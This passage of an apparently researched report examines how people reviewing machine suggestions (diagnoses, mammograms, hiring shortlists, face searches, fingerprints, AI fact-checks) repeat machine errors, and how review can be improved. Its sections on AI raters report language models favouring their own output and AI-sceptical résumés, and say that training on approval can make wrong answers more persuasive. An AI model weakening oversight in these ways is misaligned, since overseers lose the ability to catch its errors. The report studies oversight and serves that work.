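A second paper on the same trial, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), counted how many of the doctors' diagnoses were also on the AI's list. When the list omitted the right answer, 56% of the diagnoses from doctors who saw the list matched one of its wrong suggestions, compared with 40% from doctors who did not see it. Seeing the list therefore accounts for about 16 percentage points of the agreement, and the rest would probably have occurred anyway. Like a face reviewer, a doctor who has not seen the list can still make its mistakes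 seem more credible by agreeing with them.

Less experienced doctors were more likely to copy the AI's errors. Among those who saw the lists, 25% of interns' answers consisted entirely of wrong diagnoses from the list, compared with 12.5% for residents and 9.4% for fully trained doctors. Most interns said they had looked at the list soon after reading the case, while most of the others had thought of their own diagnoses first. Thinking first may have helped the senior doctors avoid the AI's errors, but they also knew more medicine, and the effects of the two can't be separated in this trial.

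### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating presented as the output of a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

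The last column below combines the rates to estimate the radiologists' accuracy on those 40 mammograms:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Copying every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. Inexperienced radiologists corrected about 20% of the wrong suggestions but also overturned about 20% of the right ones. If most of their wrong ratings repeated the suggestion, their agreement was almost no evidence that the suggestion was right.

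The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The product appeared perfect for the first ten images and then gave the wrong rating for 30% of the rest. Radiologists who used such a product for months would probably learn to distrust it. Some of the wrongly rated mammograms may also have been harder to read.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that avoids the second problem, because the same people read the same scans with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. The table covers the scans on which the AI wrongly marked one:

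| Readers' experience | Called the scan normal without AI | Called the scan normal with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the exact figures are unreliable. Without AI, the three groups did about equally well on these scans, so a test of unaided skill would not have shown how easily the inexperienced readers were swayed. Dratsch's radiologists also differed little when the suggestion was right. A hospital would need to test its staff on cases where the machine is wrong to find out who can catch its errors.

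This may also help explain why experience seemed to matter so little among passport staff and fingerprint examiners. The studies of these groups measured how well people compared images, not how well they resisted a wrong result from a machine.

A reviewer can also read an image correctly and still act on an AI's error. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents rated breast images and recommended what to do next. Wrong AI estimates did not significantly reduce the accuracy of their ratings. But in 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, the residents changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate, so measuring only the ratings would have missed most of the harm. They rated the image wrongly but recommended the right action in only 4.3% of evaluations.

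Sometimes AI changes only how sure the reviewer is. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents sometimes changed a rating because the AI output showed them something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A surgeon who later reads the report cannot tell that some of its confidence came from the AI.

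### Hiring from a biased list

Researchers seldom know which applicant would have done a job best, so they can't easily measure a recruiter's accuracy. They can instead show people equally qualified applicants and check whether the AI's recommendations change their choices.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, using résumés that indicated race through names and membership of affinity groups. Some participants worked without AI, and others saw simulated AI recommendations that either treated the races equally or favoured one of them. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, people chose applicants of every race at about the same rate. When the AI favoured one group, people chose that group up to 90% of the time.

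People who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were still sometimes influenced by them. Taking an implicit association test, which measured unconscious associations between race and social status, weakened the effect. Participants who took it before screening were 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the usual stereotypes. This is a modest improvement, and a recruiter who took the test once might soon forget about it.

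People chose neutrally without AI, which shows that the bias came mainly from the recommendations. An employer that tested its recruiters without the software might therefore wrongly expect them to choose fairly with it.

A shortlist can produce biased hiring even when the recruiter is fair. Suppose 100 equally qualified people apply, 50 from each of two groups, and the software passes on 20, of whom 16 belong to the first group. A recruiter who chooses among those 20 without bias will still hire from the first group 80% of the time. To notice the problem, the recruiter would have to look at the 80 applicants the software left out.

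Employers may not think to check for some biases. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared how language models judged versions of the same résumé that expressed different attitudes to AI. The sceptical version was professional in tone and stressed verification and human oversight, but most models ranked it below the enthusiastic and neutral versions, and below one that did not mention AI. A company that used such a model to draw up shortlists could end up with fewer employees inclined to question the model's output.

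### Checking facts with an AI's help

People also rate the output of AI models, and developers use these ratings to train and test later models. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied how to make such ratings more accurate. Participants checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. More careful raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

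The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the people rating each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. When the researchers used people's answers for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

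This is one of the few cases in which people and a more accurate AI did better together than the AI alone. It worked partly because people rated the sentences without seeing the AI's verdicts and a fixed rule determined whose answer counted, so nobody had to decide whether to overrule the AI. It also helped that the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and that people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the doubtful sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so their result slightly overstates how well the method works, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

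They then tested nine ways of helping people with the doubtful sentences. The most successful showed people the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Individual accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than people without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

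When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% if the verdict was right. But if it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, even though the researchers had warned them it might be. The two effects roughly cancelled out, as they had for Harada's doctors. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also led people to follow the AI's errors.

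Jain and colleagues also tried a form of debate, in which people saw one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The debate did not make people more likely to follow the AI's errors, but it also did not help them when the AI was right.

These results suggest giving reviewers material they can check themselves before showing them the software's answer. For a list of diagnoses, that material could show which symptoms fit each disease and which do not.

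In a later round, however, the evidence no longer improved people's accuracy on the doubtful sentences, and the full display of evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. These people had had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time on the full set of sentences without help. An organisation that tests a display on new staff may therefore need to test it again once they have more experience.

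Practice might also explain part of the improvement in the study's best result. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when people who saw the evidence rated the doubtful sentences, compared with 89.3% in the first round without help. But some of the people who saw the evidence may have taken part before, and in the last round people without help brought overall accuracy to 90.3%.

### Choosing among a model's answers

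A list of possible answers reveals less of the model's opinion than a single verdict does, so it might make it easier for reviewers to disagree. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested this on questions where the model was unsure, by showing people its two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right, but only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and that smaller gain could have been due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

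In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by hiding the ranking. They showed people a model's three most likely answers in random order, with brief reasons but no confidence scores. The researchers recruited 416 raters online to judge 3,957 items. Their tasks included deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. For each item, the researchers used the most common answer among three raters.

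| Items | Raters correct without help | Raters correct with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Model right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Model wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the raters corrected far fewer of the model's errors. When the list included the right answer alongside the model's wrong top answer, which in principle made correction easier, raters picked the right answer only 11% of the time in one group of tasks and 16% in another. Choosing at random from three answers would have been right 33% of the time.

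The raters did not know which answer the model had ranked higher, so deference to its ranking can't explain their errors. Presumably, some of the same features that led the model to rank the wrong answer higher also convinced the raters, or they found the model's explanation of that answer more persuasive. Shuffling a list and hiding its scores therefore may not stop people from repeating a model's mistakes.

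Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational and did not establish that the lists caused all of these differences. In some tasks, the model that produced the lists could not search the web, while the version whose accuracy they measured could. The poorer lists may have contributed to a 26-point drop in accuracy on one set of factual questions.

A small change in average accuracy can hide a serious change in safety. Raters correctly judged 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans without help but only 81.2% with the three answers, so their error rate on these plans rose from about 10% to 19%. They became more accurate about safe plans, which partly offset the drop in the average but would not help anyone harmed by an unsafe plan.

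The errors of people who worked without help overlapped less with the model's (a correlation of 0.41) than a second AI model's errors did (0.60). If someone could always tell whether to trust the people or the model, accuracy would rise from the model's 65.3% to 78.0%. But Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and sources of answers, and even the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone. Jain's success may therefore not carry over to tasks where the AI's confidence is a poorer guide to its errors.

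### When a model decides what the reviewer sees

In Shi's experiment, the raters saw everything they were judging. But someone who uses a model to sort a large amount of work may see only the items it ranks highest, and so can't pick out a good item it ranked too low.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models rank AI safety research proposals. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. In the final test of 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

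Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the test is too small to rank the models.

The test also favours the human researchers somewhat. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the researchers felt strongly confident and had scored one proposal much higher. Before the discussions and this selection, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The 77% therefore applies to fairly clear cases. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to the best research.

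Even so, the results are a reason not to let these models choose which proposals a person reads. If a model ranks ten proposals no better than chance and forwards only the top three, it will leave out the best one 70% of the time. The reader might pick the best of the three and believe that the process had worked well, because they couldn't tell from those three that a better one was missing.

A ranking can also be biased because language models that act as judges tend to favour their own output. If a model with this bias ranked a mixture of human and AI drafts, the best human draft might never reach the editor. The editor could then wrongly conclude that the AI wrote better than people, and rely on it more.

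People's choices can in turn affect what later models produce. Jain and colleagues warn that when raters can't judge answers reliably, their feedback may reward answers that only look good. There is some evidence that training on human approval can make a model's wrong answers more persuasive. Reviewers could then have fewer errors to catch but find each one harder to recognise, as with better face recognition software.

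## Records from deployed systems: wrongful arrests and agency figures

Researchers who run an experiment know which candidates are wrong, but police usually find out only if an alibi or another suspect turns up. The best-documented errors are therefore those that ended in a lawsuit or an official inquiry. Records of these cases can show in detail how several people failed to catch a wrong candidate, but they are much less useful for estimating how often reviewers do catch one.

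### Brandon Mayfield

On March 11, 2004, bombs exploded on commuter trains in Madrid. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and the FBI searched its database for a match. According to CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006), the search returned 20 candidates, and an FBI examiner declared the fourth a certain match. The print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners then accepted the identification, as did a fingerprint expert the court appointed after Mayfield's arrest.

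According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the FBI Laboratory identified Mayfield as the source of the print on March 19, and agents began watching him around the clock. They learned that he was a Muslim and had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. On April 13, the Spanish police sent a negative report on the match, but the laboratory did not re-examine the print. Agents arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19, the Spanish police identified an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source, and Mayfield went free the next day.

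The examiner chose the computer's fourth-ranked candidate, so simple deference to the ranking can't explain the mistake. The Inspector General ruled out excessive faith in the search technology as a contributing cause. The main causes were that the two prints were unusually similar and that the examiners relied on extremely tiny details and accepted inadequate explanations for the differences. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work* (2006) quotes the Inspector General as saying that the examiners overlooked "important differences".

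Another cause was circular reasoning. After the examiners saw Mayfield's clear print, they began to find its features in the blurred one from Madrid. The Inspector General compared the features they had marked for the search with those they marked after the comparison, and found that some features they used to identify Mayfield do not exist in Daoud's prints. The separate analysis step in ACE-V guards against this only if the examiner keeps to the first reading.

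In the FBI's 2011 study, examiners worked separately, and no two made the same false identification. The examiners who checked Mayfield's print, by contrast, were reviewing a colleague's conclusion in a terrorism investigation. The Inspector General examined both the independence of the verification and the pressure of the case as possible sources of error. Blind verification might have helped, though an examiner who knew nothing about the case could also have mistakenly matched two prints this similar. According to a passage of the report reproduced by Forensic Resources, a database of this size raises the danger of a close non-match, and examiners need to take particular care with the candidates it returns.

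### Robert Williams

Robert Williams had two driving licence photographs in Michigan's gallery, one expired and one current. The Michigan State Police searched the gallery for Detroit police using two programs. According to Merino and colleagues, the newer program ranked the expired photograph ninth and left the current one off its list of 243 candidates, while the older program listed neither photograph.

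The analyst seems to have relied more on the newer program, which dated from about 2018, than on the other, which dated from 2011. This was reasonable, but the absence of Williams's current photograph should still have raised a doubt. If he had been the thief, that photograph would probably have looked at least as much like the man in the video as his older one. Its absence isn't strong evidence of innocence, because a poor probe image can keep even a true match off a list.

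Again, the reviewer did not just accept the software's first choice: the analyst passed over eight higher-ranked faces before choosing Williams. The analyst reported several features consistent with the probe, but also noted its poor quality. Rejecting the first eight faces was correct if none of them was the thief, but it did not stop the analyst from misidentifying Williams.

A photo lineup followed, and police arrested Williams in January 2020. He spent about 30 hours in custody, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a later Florida case.

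Lineups or similar checks appear in several other cases that Inquest's *Tech Won’t Fix Eyewitness Identification* describes:

| Person and place | What police counted as confirmation | What pointed the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | A witness identified his photograph | A receipt placed him 30 miles away |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | The victim picked him from a lineup | He had visible tattoos and a narrower face |
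| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | The victim picked her from a lineup | She was eight months pregnant |

In all three cases, the contrary evidence was strong, and police could have found most of it before the arrest. Prosecutors insisted for months that Oliver might have got his tattoos after the crime.

### Christopher Gatlin and a lineup that nearly worked

A detective in the St. Louis area used facial recognition software to search for men who had assaulted a security guard. The surveillance picture was blurry, and one of the men wore a surgical mask and a hood. The software returned a list that included Christopher Gatlin, a father of four with no apparent connection to the assault.

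The guard remembered little about the attack, but detectives showed him six photographs, including Gatlin's. According to Inquest, he narrowed them down to Gatlin's and one other, then chose the other man. That man was presumably a filler, so the lineup had worked as a test. The guard had failed to support the lead and had shown that his memory was unreliable.

The detective then told the guard to "think about the characteristics" of the attackers. When the guard recalled a hat, the detective had him cover the top of each photograph with a hand. The guard picked Gatlin, and the detective said "OK!" and told him to circle and sign the photograph. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, and he spent about 17 months in jail before prosecutors dropped the case.

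In this case, the person running the lineup, who knew which photograph was the suspect's, was more at fault than the witness. A report of only the witness's final choice would have looked like ordinary confirmation.

### Jalil Richardson: five apparent confirmations

Three of the cases that became public in 2026 came from Jacksonville, Florida. One began in April 2025, when a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car in a supermarket car park. An officer ran a face search using surveillance footage. The search led to Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, with what police called an 85% match.

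Action News Jax's *JSO* published the sheriff's office's account of what happened next. The buyer picked Richardson from a photo lineup, and the buyer's brother, who had also met the seller, picked him from another. A judge found probable cause and signed an arrest warrant. The buyer identified Richardson again at a hearing where Richardson had a lawyer, after which a second judge found probable cause. Prosecutors then filed charges. They dropped the case only after Richardson's lawyer produced timesheets showing he was at work in North Carolina when the seller handed over the car.

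The sheriff's office argued that face recognition was "one tool among many" and told Action News Jax that people were wrong to assume the match had been the deciding factor. But Richardson's wife said an officer had told her the 85% match was the reason for the charge. The sheriff's office may be right that the lineups persuaded the judges, but the face search had picked out the man the witnesses saw in those lineups.

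The identifications look much stronger if one ignores that police found Richardson through a face search. In the lineup example with invented figures, witnesses picked 60% of guilty suspects, 7% of ordinary innocent suspects and 30% of innocent lookalikes. Suppose the odds that a face search has found the right man are 1 to 4. If an innocent suspect would be an ordinary one, two independent identifications would raise the odds to about 18 to 1, a 95% probability of guilt. If he would be a lookalike, they would raise the odds only to even, a 50% probability. If the same lookalikes would also fool both witnesses, the second identification would add nothing, and the odds would be 1 to 2, a probability of about 33%.

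The buyer's identification in court added even less, because he had already chosen Richardson's photograph. The judges made a legal judgment but added no new evidence about who sold the car. So the timesheets were the first evidence in this sequence that did not depend on Richardson's appearance.

The sheriff's office also said that the buyer's lineup included "other potential suspects". This may have been loose wording for fillers, in which case it doesn't matter. But if the other photographs did show possible suspects, the lineup had the same weakness as a candidate list, because police could not have recognised a wrong choice.

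### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

The second Jacksonville case involves an attempt to lure a girl from a McDonald's in neighbouring Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. The San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* reports that the local State Attorney's Office has named Robert Dillon and Richardson as people wrongly suspected partly because of face recognition. The following account of how police came to arrest Dillon is based on allegations by the ACLU, which is suing on his behalf.

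An officer used a mobile phone to photograph surveillance footage on a computer screen. The man's face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. A Jacksonville sergeant apparently ran these pictures through a face search and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The investigating officer received only that name and percentage, with no list to review and no information about how many other candidates the software had returned or what scores they had.

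The officer telephoned Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Police then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who said she was 100% sure that Dillon was the man. She had been busy with other work during the incident but recognised the suspect as a regular customer.

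Her identification was valuable if she knew the customer well. But she knew him from repeated visits, which was evidence that he was not Dillon, who would have had to travel more than 600 miles for each one. The officer counted her choice of photograph and apparently gave no weight to the rest of what she had said.

He also asked for licence-plate records, and cameras in the county had not picked up either of Dillon's vehicles around the day of the incident. This was weaker evidence, because Dillon could have come in another car. According to the complaint, the warrant application left out the plate search, the manager's remark about a regular customer and Dillon's denial. It did include the 93% and the fact that the manager had chosen the same man as the software. A judge signed the warrant, and Dillon spent a night in jail in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

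If these allegations are true, three people missed the error for different reasons. The sergeant forwarded a doubtful result without its context. The investigating officer ignored good reasons to doubt it, and the judge never saw those reasons. More training in comparing faces might have helped the sergeant, but probably not the judge.

Something similar happened in a Cleveland murder case, although the suspect, a man named Tolbert, may well have been the right person. Police testified that a face search had returned several people, including him. The ACLU of Ohio writes that police concealed the use of face recognition when they asked a judge for a warrant to search his home. They found evidence there and charged him. The trial judge later excluded that evidence because the warrant was invalid, and prosecutors appealed. A warrant application that conceals a face search is incomplete even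 if the lead is correct, so counting successful leads can miss failures of review.

### Suspects who live far away

The third Jacksonville arrest was of a man reporters call Nick. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, reports that a deputy arrested him for soliciting a child online after relying on face recognition instead of fully investigating. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, puts the cost to him at $45,000. Nick lived in Jacksonville, which makes him an exception among the recent cases.

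In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee, where she lived, at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, who were investigating bank thefts there. The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*, a lawyer's blog post that also discusses her case, says she spent months in jail and was extradited to Fargo without anyone checking whether she was the right suspect. The ACLU also lists Randal Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited, and Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident wanted by police in Maryland.

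A search through a very large gallery returns lookalikes from everywhere it covers, while people who commit local crimes often live nearby. Suppose that 20% of the culprits in some type of crime live more than 100 miles away, and that 95% of the lookalikes a search returns do. Learning that a candidate lives that far away then cuts the odds of guilt to about a fifth of what they were, though it does not prove innocence. The detective is best placed to notice this, because a reviewer who compares only faces will miss it, and so will a witness looking at a lineup.

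### The Kentucky ruling

On August 30, 2024, a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's camera through face recognition software, which matched it to two men, according to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter post about the lawsuit against Kilmer. One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska resident whose old booking photograph was on file, and the other had a Facebook profile. The two men reportedly looked quite different, and the lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer settled on Osorio.

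Police arrested Osorio, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. On November 6, 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, quotes him as writing that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

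Meredith also held that Kilmer does not have qualified immunity at this stage. Qualified immunity protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right. The judge saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion.

None of this establishes what Kilmer did. When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit, the judge generally assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the case continues.

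The ruling may also reach fewer cases than it first appears to. Osorio's complaint describes an arrest with no corroboration at all, while Jacksonville police could point to a witness who had picked Dillon and two who had picked Richardson. If a court accepts such an identification as corroboration, a rule against relying on AI alone would not have prevented either arrest. (Detroit and Indiana have gone further and prohibit arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup.)

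Police policies already included much the same rule that the judge stated. Under a policy text from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause for an arrest. Osorio's complaint describes a similar policy in Florence, and Jacksonville Beach's rules describe results as "strictly investigative leads". Evidently an officer can know the rule and still treat a match as an identification, or believe that a lineup has satisfied the rule.

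### How many errors never become public

As of July 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face searches. More than half involved a witness who picked the wrong person from a photo lineup. Merino and colleagues counted at least seven wrongful arrests in their 2025 paper.

Much of the increase comes from arrests made years earlier. Gatlin's arrest took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five. Several arrests from 2025 and 2026 may therefore still be unknown, and a low count for recent years would not show that police had become more careful.

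Some cases may never become public. The two wrong suspects whom Jacksonville prosecutors identified did not include Nick, whose case reporters revealed in September 2026. A judge had ordered officials to expunge his record, which protects an innocent man from further harm but also removes the paperwork an auditor would need to count the mistake.

Prosecutors also keep a list of officers whose credibility is in doubt, known as a Brady list. The deputy who arrested Nick isn't on it. A spokesman told Webster-Bass that officers generally go on the list for offences such as dishonesty, not for mistakes. The list therefore can't be used to find officers who have wrongly relied on a face match.

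The evidence of innocence in the known cases was also unusually clear. Richardson had timesheets, Parks had a receipt and Woodruff was visibly pregnant. An innocent person who spent the evening at home alone would find it much harder to get the charges dropped. Even Parks seriously considered a plea deal, and if he had accepted one, the police might have recorded his arrest as a success.

Francisco Arteaga pleaded guilty to an armed robbery after almost four years in jail awaiting trial. He had said he was visiting relatives at the time of the robbery. An appeals court had ruled that he was entitled to information about the reliability of the face search, but prosecutors argued successfully that a New Jersey court could not compel New York police to hand it over. His plea does not settle whether the search found the right man, but a police force that used convictions to measure the accuracy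 of its searches would count this one as correct.

### Searches, rejections and successful leads

Searches far outnumber known errors. Clearview AI, which sells face searches, said in May 2023 that it had run nearly a million of them for American police, according to Inquest. Florida's shared system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and at least 196 agencies could use it.

Estimating how dangerous a lead is would require knowing how many leads police acted on and what share of those named the wrong person. Dividing 15 wrongful arrests by a million searches gives about one in 67,000, but the arrests involved several companies' software and continued after 2023, while the searches came from a single company. Many searches also return nobody useful or produce a lead that police drop, so the result isn't an error rate.

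The number of searches in which a reviewer picked nobody would also be useful, but that outcome can mean the reviewer either caught an error or missed the culprit. In Arteaga's case, New Jersey's state intelligence centre ran the first search, found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York police, who extracted their own stills and found Arteaga. Two shop employees later picked him from separate lineups. The centre's log would look the same whether he was innocent, in which case the centre was right to return nobody and the detectives bypassed its answer, or guilty, in which case the first search missed him.

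Even a complete log would not be enough. Suppose two offices each review 1,000 lists, of which half contain the true match. These figures are invented:

| Outcome | Careful office | Careless office |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer picks nobody, and the true match is absent | 480 | 300 |
| Reviewer picks nobody, but the true match is present | 120 | 300 |
| Reviewer picks the true match | 370 | 180 |
| Reviewer picks the wrong person | 30 | 220 |

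Both offices could report that their reviewers rejected 60% of lists and sent out 400 leads, but 7.5% of the careful office's leads are wrong, compared with 55% of the other's. Because the rejection rates are identical, readers cannot use them to tell which office to trust, even though a high rate might sound like evidence of strict review.

Agencies could learn more by following every lead to its end and recording what confirmed or disproved it. A fingerprint at the scene or the suspect's phone records would be much stronger evidence than a witness who agreed that the faces looked alike. Agencies would also need to follow up the leads that police dropped, or the figures would cover only the ones that detectives believed. Arrests would be a particularly poor measure of success, because the search that led to Richardson would have counted as a success the whole time he was in jail.

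Some leads will remain unresolved however carefully an agency keeps records. The Houston crime laboratory avoided this problem in a blind test of its fingerprint examiners because it had planted the prints and knew the right answers. Court files would not have recorded any of the examiners' correct rejections. Police forces could test face searches in the same way, using photographs of volunteers, some in the gallery and some not. The photographs would need to be as poor as those from real cases. Each test would also need to continue until a detective would normally decide whether to seek a warrant, because a test that stopped when the analyst chose a face would have missed what the detective did in Gatlin's lineup.

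## Review procedures and legal requirements meant to make oversight work

In the Detroit and Jacksonville cases, people reviewed the software's results before police made an arrest. Requiring a review is not enough, so researchers and laboratories have proposed stricter procedures. Blind verification, planting known answers and choosing reviewers by ability have all been tested to some extent. The other procedures are supported mainly by studies of how reviewers make mistakes.

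### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Linear sequential unmasking controls the order in which an examiner receives information. Under the 2015 proposal in *Context Management Toolbox*, examiners analyse the crime-scene evidence before they see the suspect's, state how confident they are in that analysis, and may then make only limited changes to it. This is meant to prevent the kind of circular reasoning that led FBI examiners to find Mayfield's features in the Madrid print. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on this order of work partly because of that case.

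Stewart and Kukucka recommend an extended version for face searches. Reviewers would never see irrelevant information, such as a criminal record. They would see the software's score only after recording a decision, and if they then changed their minds, both answers would stay on file. This may not prevent bias, but it would help a supervisor detect it. If a reviewer often switches to the top-ranked face after seeing the ranks, the final answers are not independent of the software.

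There is good evidence that outside information sways examiners. In a 2006 experiment by Dror and Charlton, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Some of those changes might have happened anyway. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners on prints they had judged about seven months earlier. Even without such information, the examiners changed about 10% of their identifications and exclusions, mostly to "inconclusive".

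There is less evidence that unmasking solves the problem. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, seeing verdicts on earlier pairs made people more inclined to answer "match" even before they saw the next verdict. Unmasking also can't help a reviewer whose first impression is wrong because two faces look alike. It adds little work, though, beyond recording each step.

### Shuffling the list and removing scores

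Shuffling is meant to stop reviewers from favouring candidates at the top of the list. Fingerprint examiners in Dror and Wertheim's study showed this bias. Gibb and Riemen worry that if 95% of hits are ranked first, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. The Dutch national police hide names and most case details from their fingerprint examiners but still show them the scores. They are still considering whether to remove the scores and shuffle the list.

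The main drawback of shuffling the list is that review takes longer. Suppose a list has ten candidates, and the true match, if present, is ranked first 95% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be in any other position. An examiner working down the ranked list will need 1.25 comparisons on average to reach the match, compared with 5.5 on a shuffled list. When the true match is absent, shuffling adds no time, because the examiner has to compare all ten candidates either way.

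Experiments have not shown a clear gain in accuracy from hiding scores or shuffling the order. Naser and colleagues' participants did slightly better without percentages, but the difference could have been due to chance. Shi and colleagues' raters repeated a model's mistakes even though its answers appeared in random order without scores. Shuffling may still be worthwhile when a reviewer is supposed to give an independent opinion, because someone who never saw the ranking can't have deferred to it.

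### Blind verification

In ordinary forensic verification, the second examiner knows what the first one concluded. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call this worse than ineffective, because it gives the impression that two people independently reached the same answer. They discuss a 2023 proficiency test in which examiners compared four bullets with samples from a gun that had fired none of them. For the three harder bullets, about 19% of the answers were false identifications. One examiner who made this error had asked a colleague to check the work, and the colleague, who knew the conclusion, agreed with it without further discussion.

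A field study of European firearms casework, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*, found that the odds of two examiners disagreeing were about five times higher when the second didn't know the first one's conclusion. For example, if 5% of second examiners disagree when they know the conclusion, about 21% would disagree when they don't. The difference was larger when the first examiner had higher professional status. Nobody knew the right answers in these cases, so the study can't show how many of the extra disagreements caught errors. Some second examiners who didn't know the first conclusion may have wrongly rejected correct identifications.

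The fingerprint studies suggest that blind verification would catch most errors, since examiners rarely repeat one another's false identifications. A different examiner also seems to catch more errors than the same examiner looking again. In the 2012 retest by Ulery and colleagues, examiners repeated 30% of their own erroneous exclusions, while in the 2022 study other examiners repeated only 15% of such errors.

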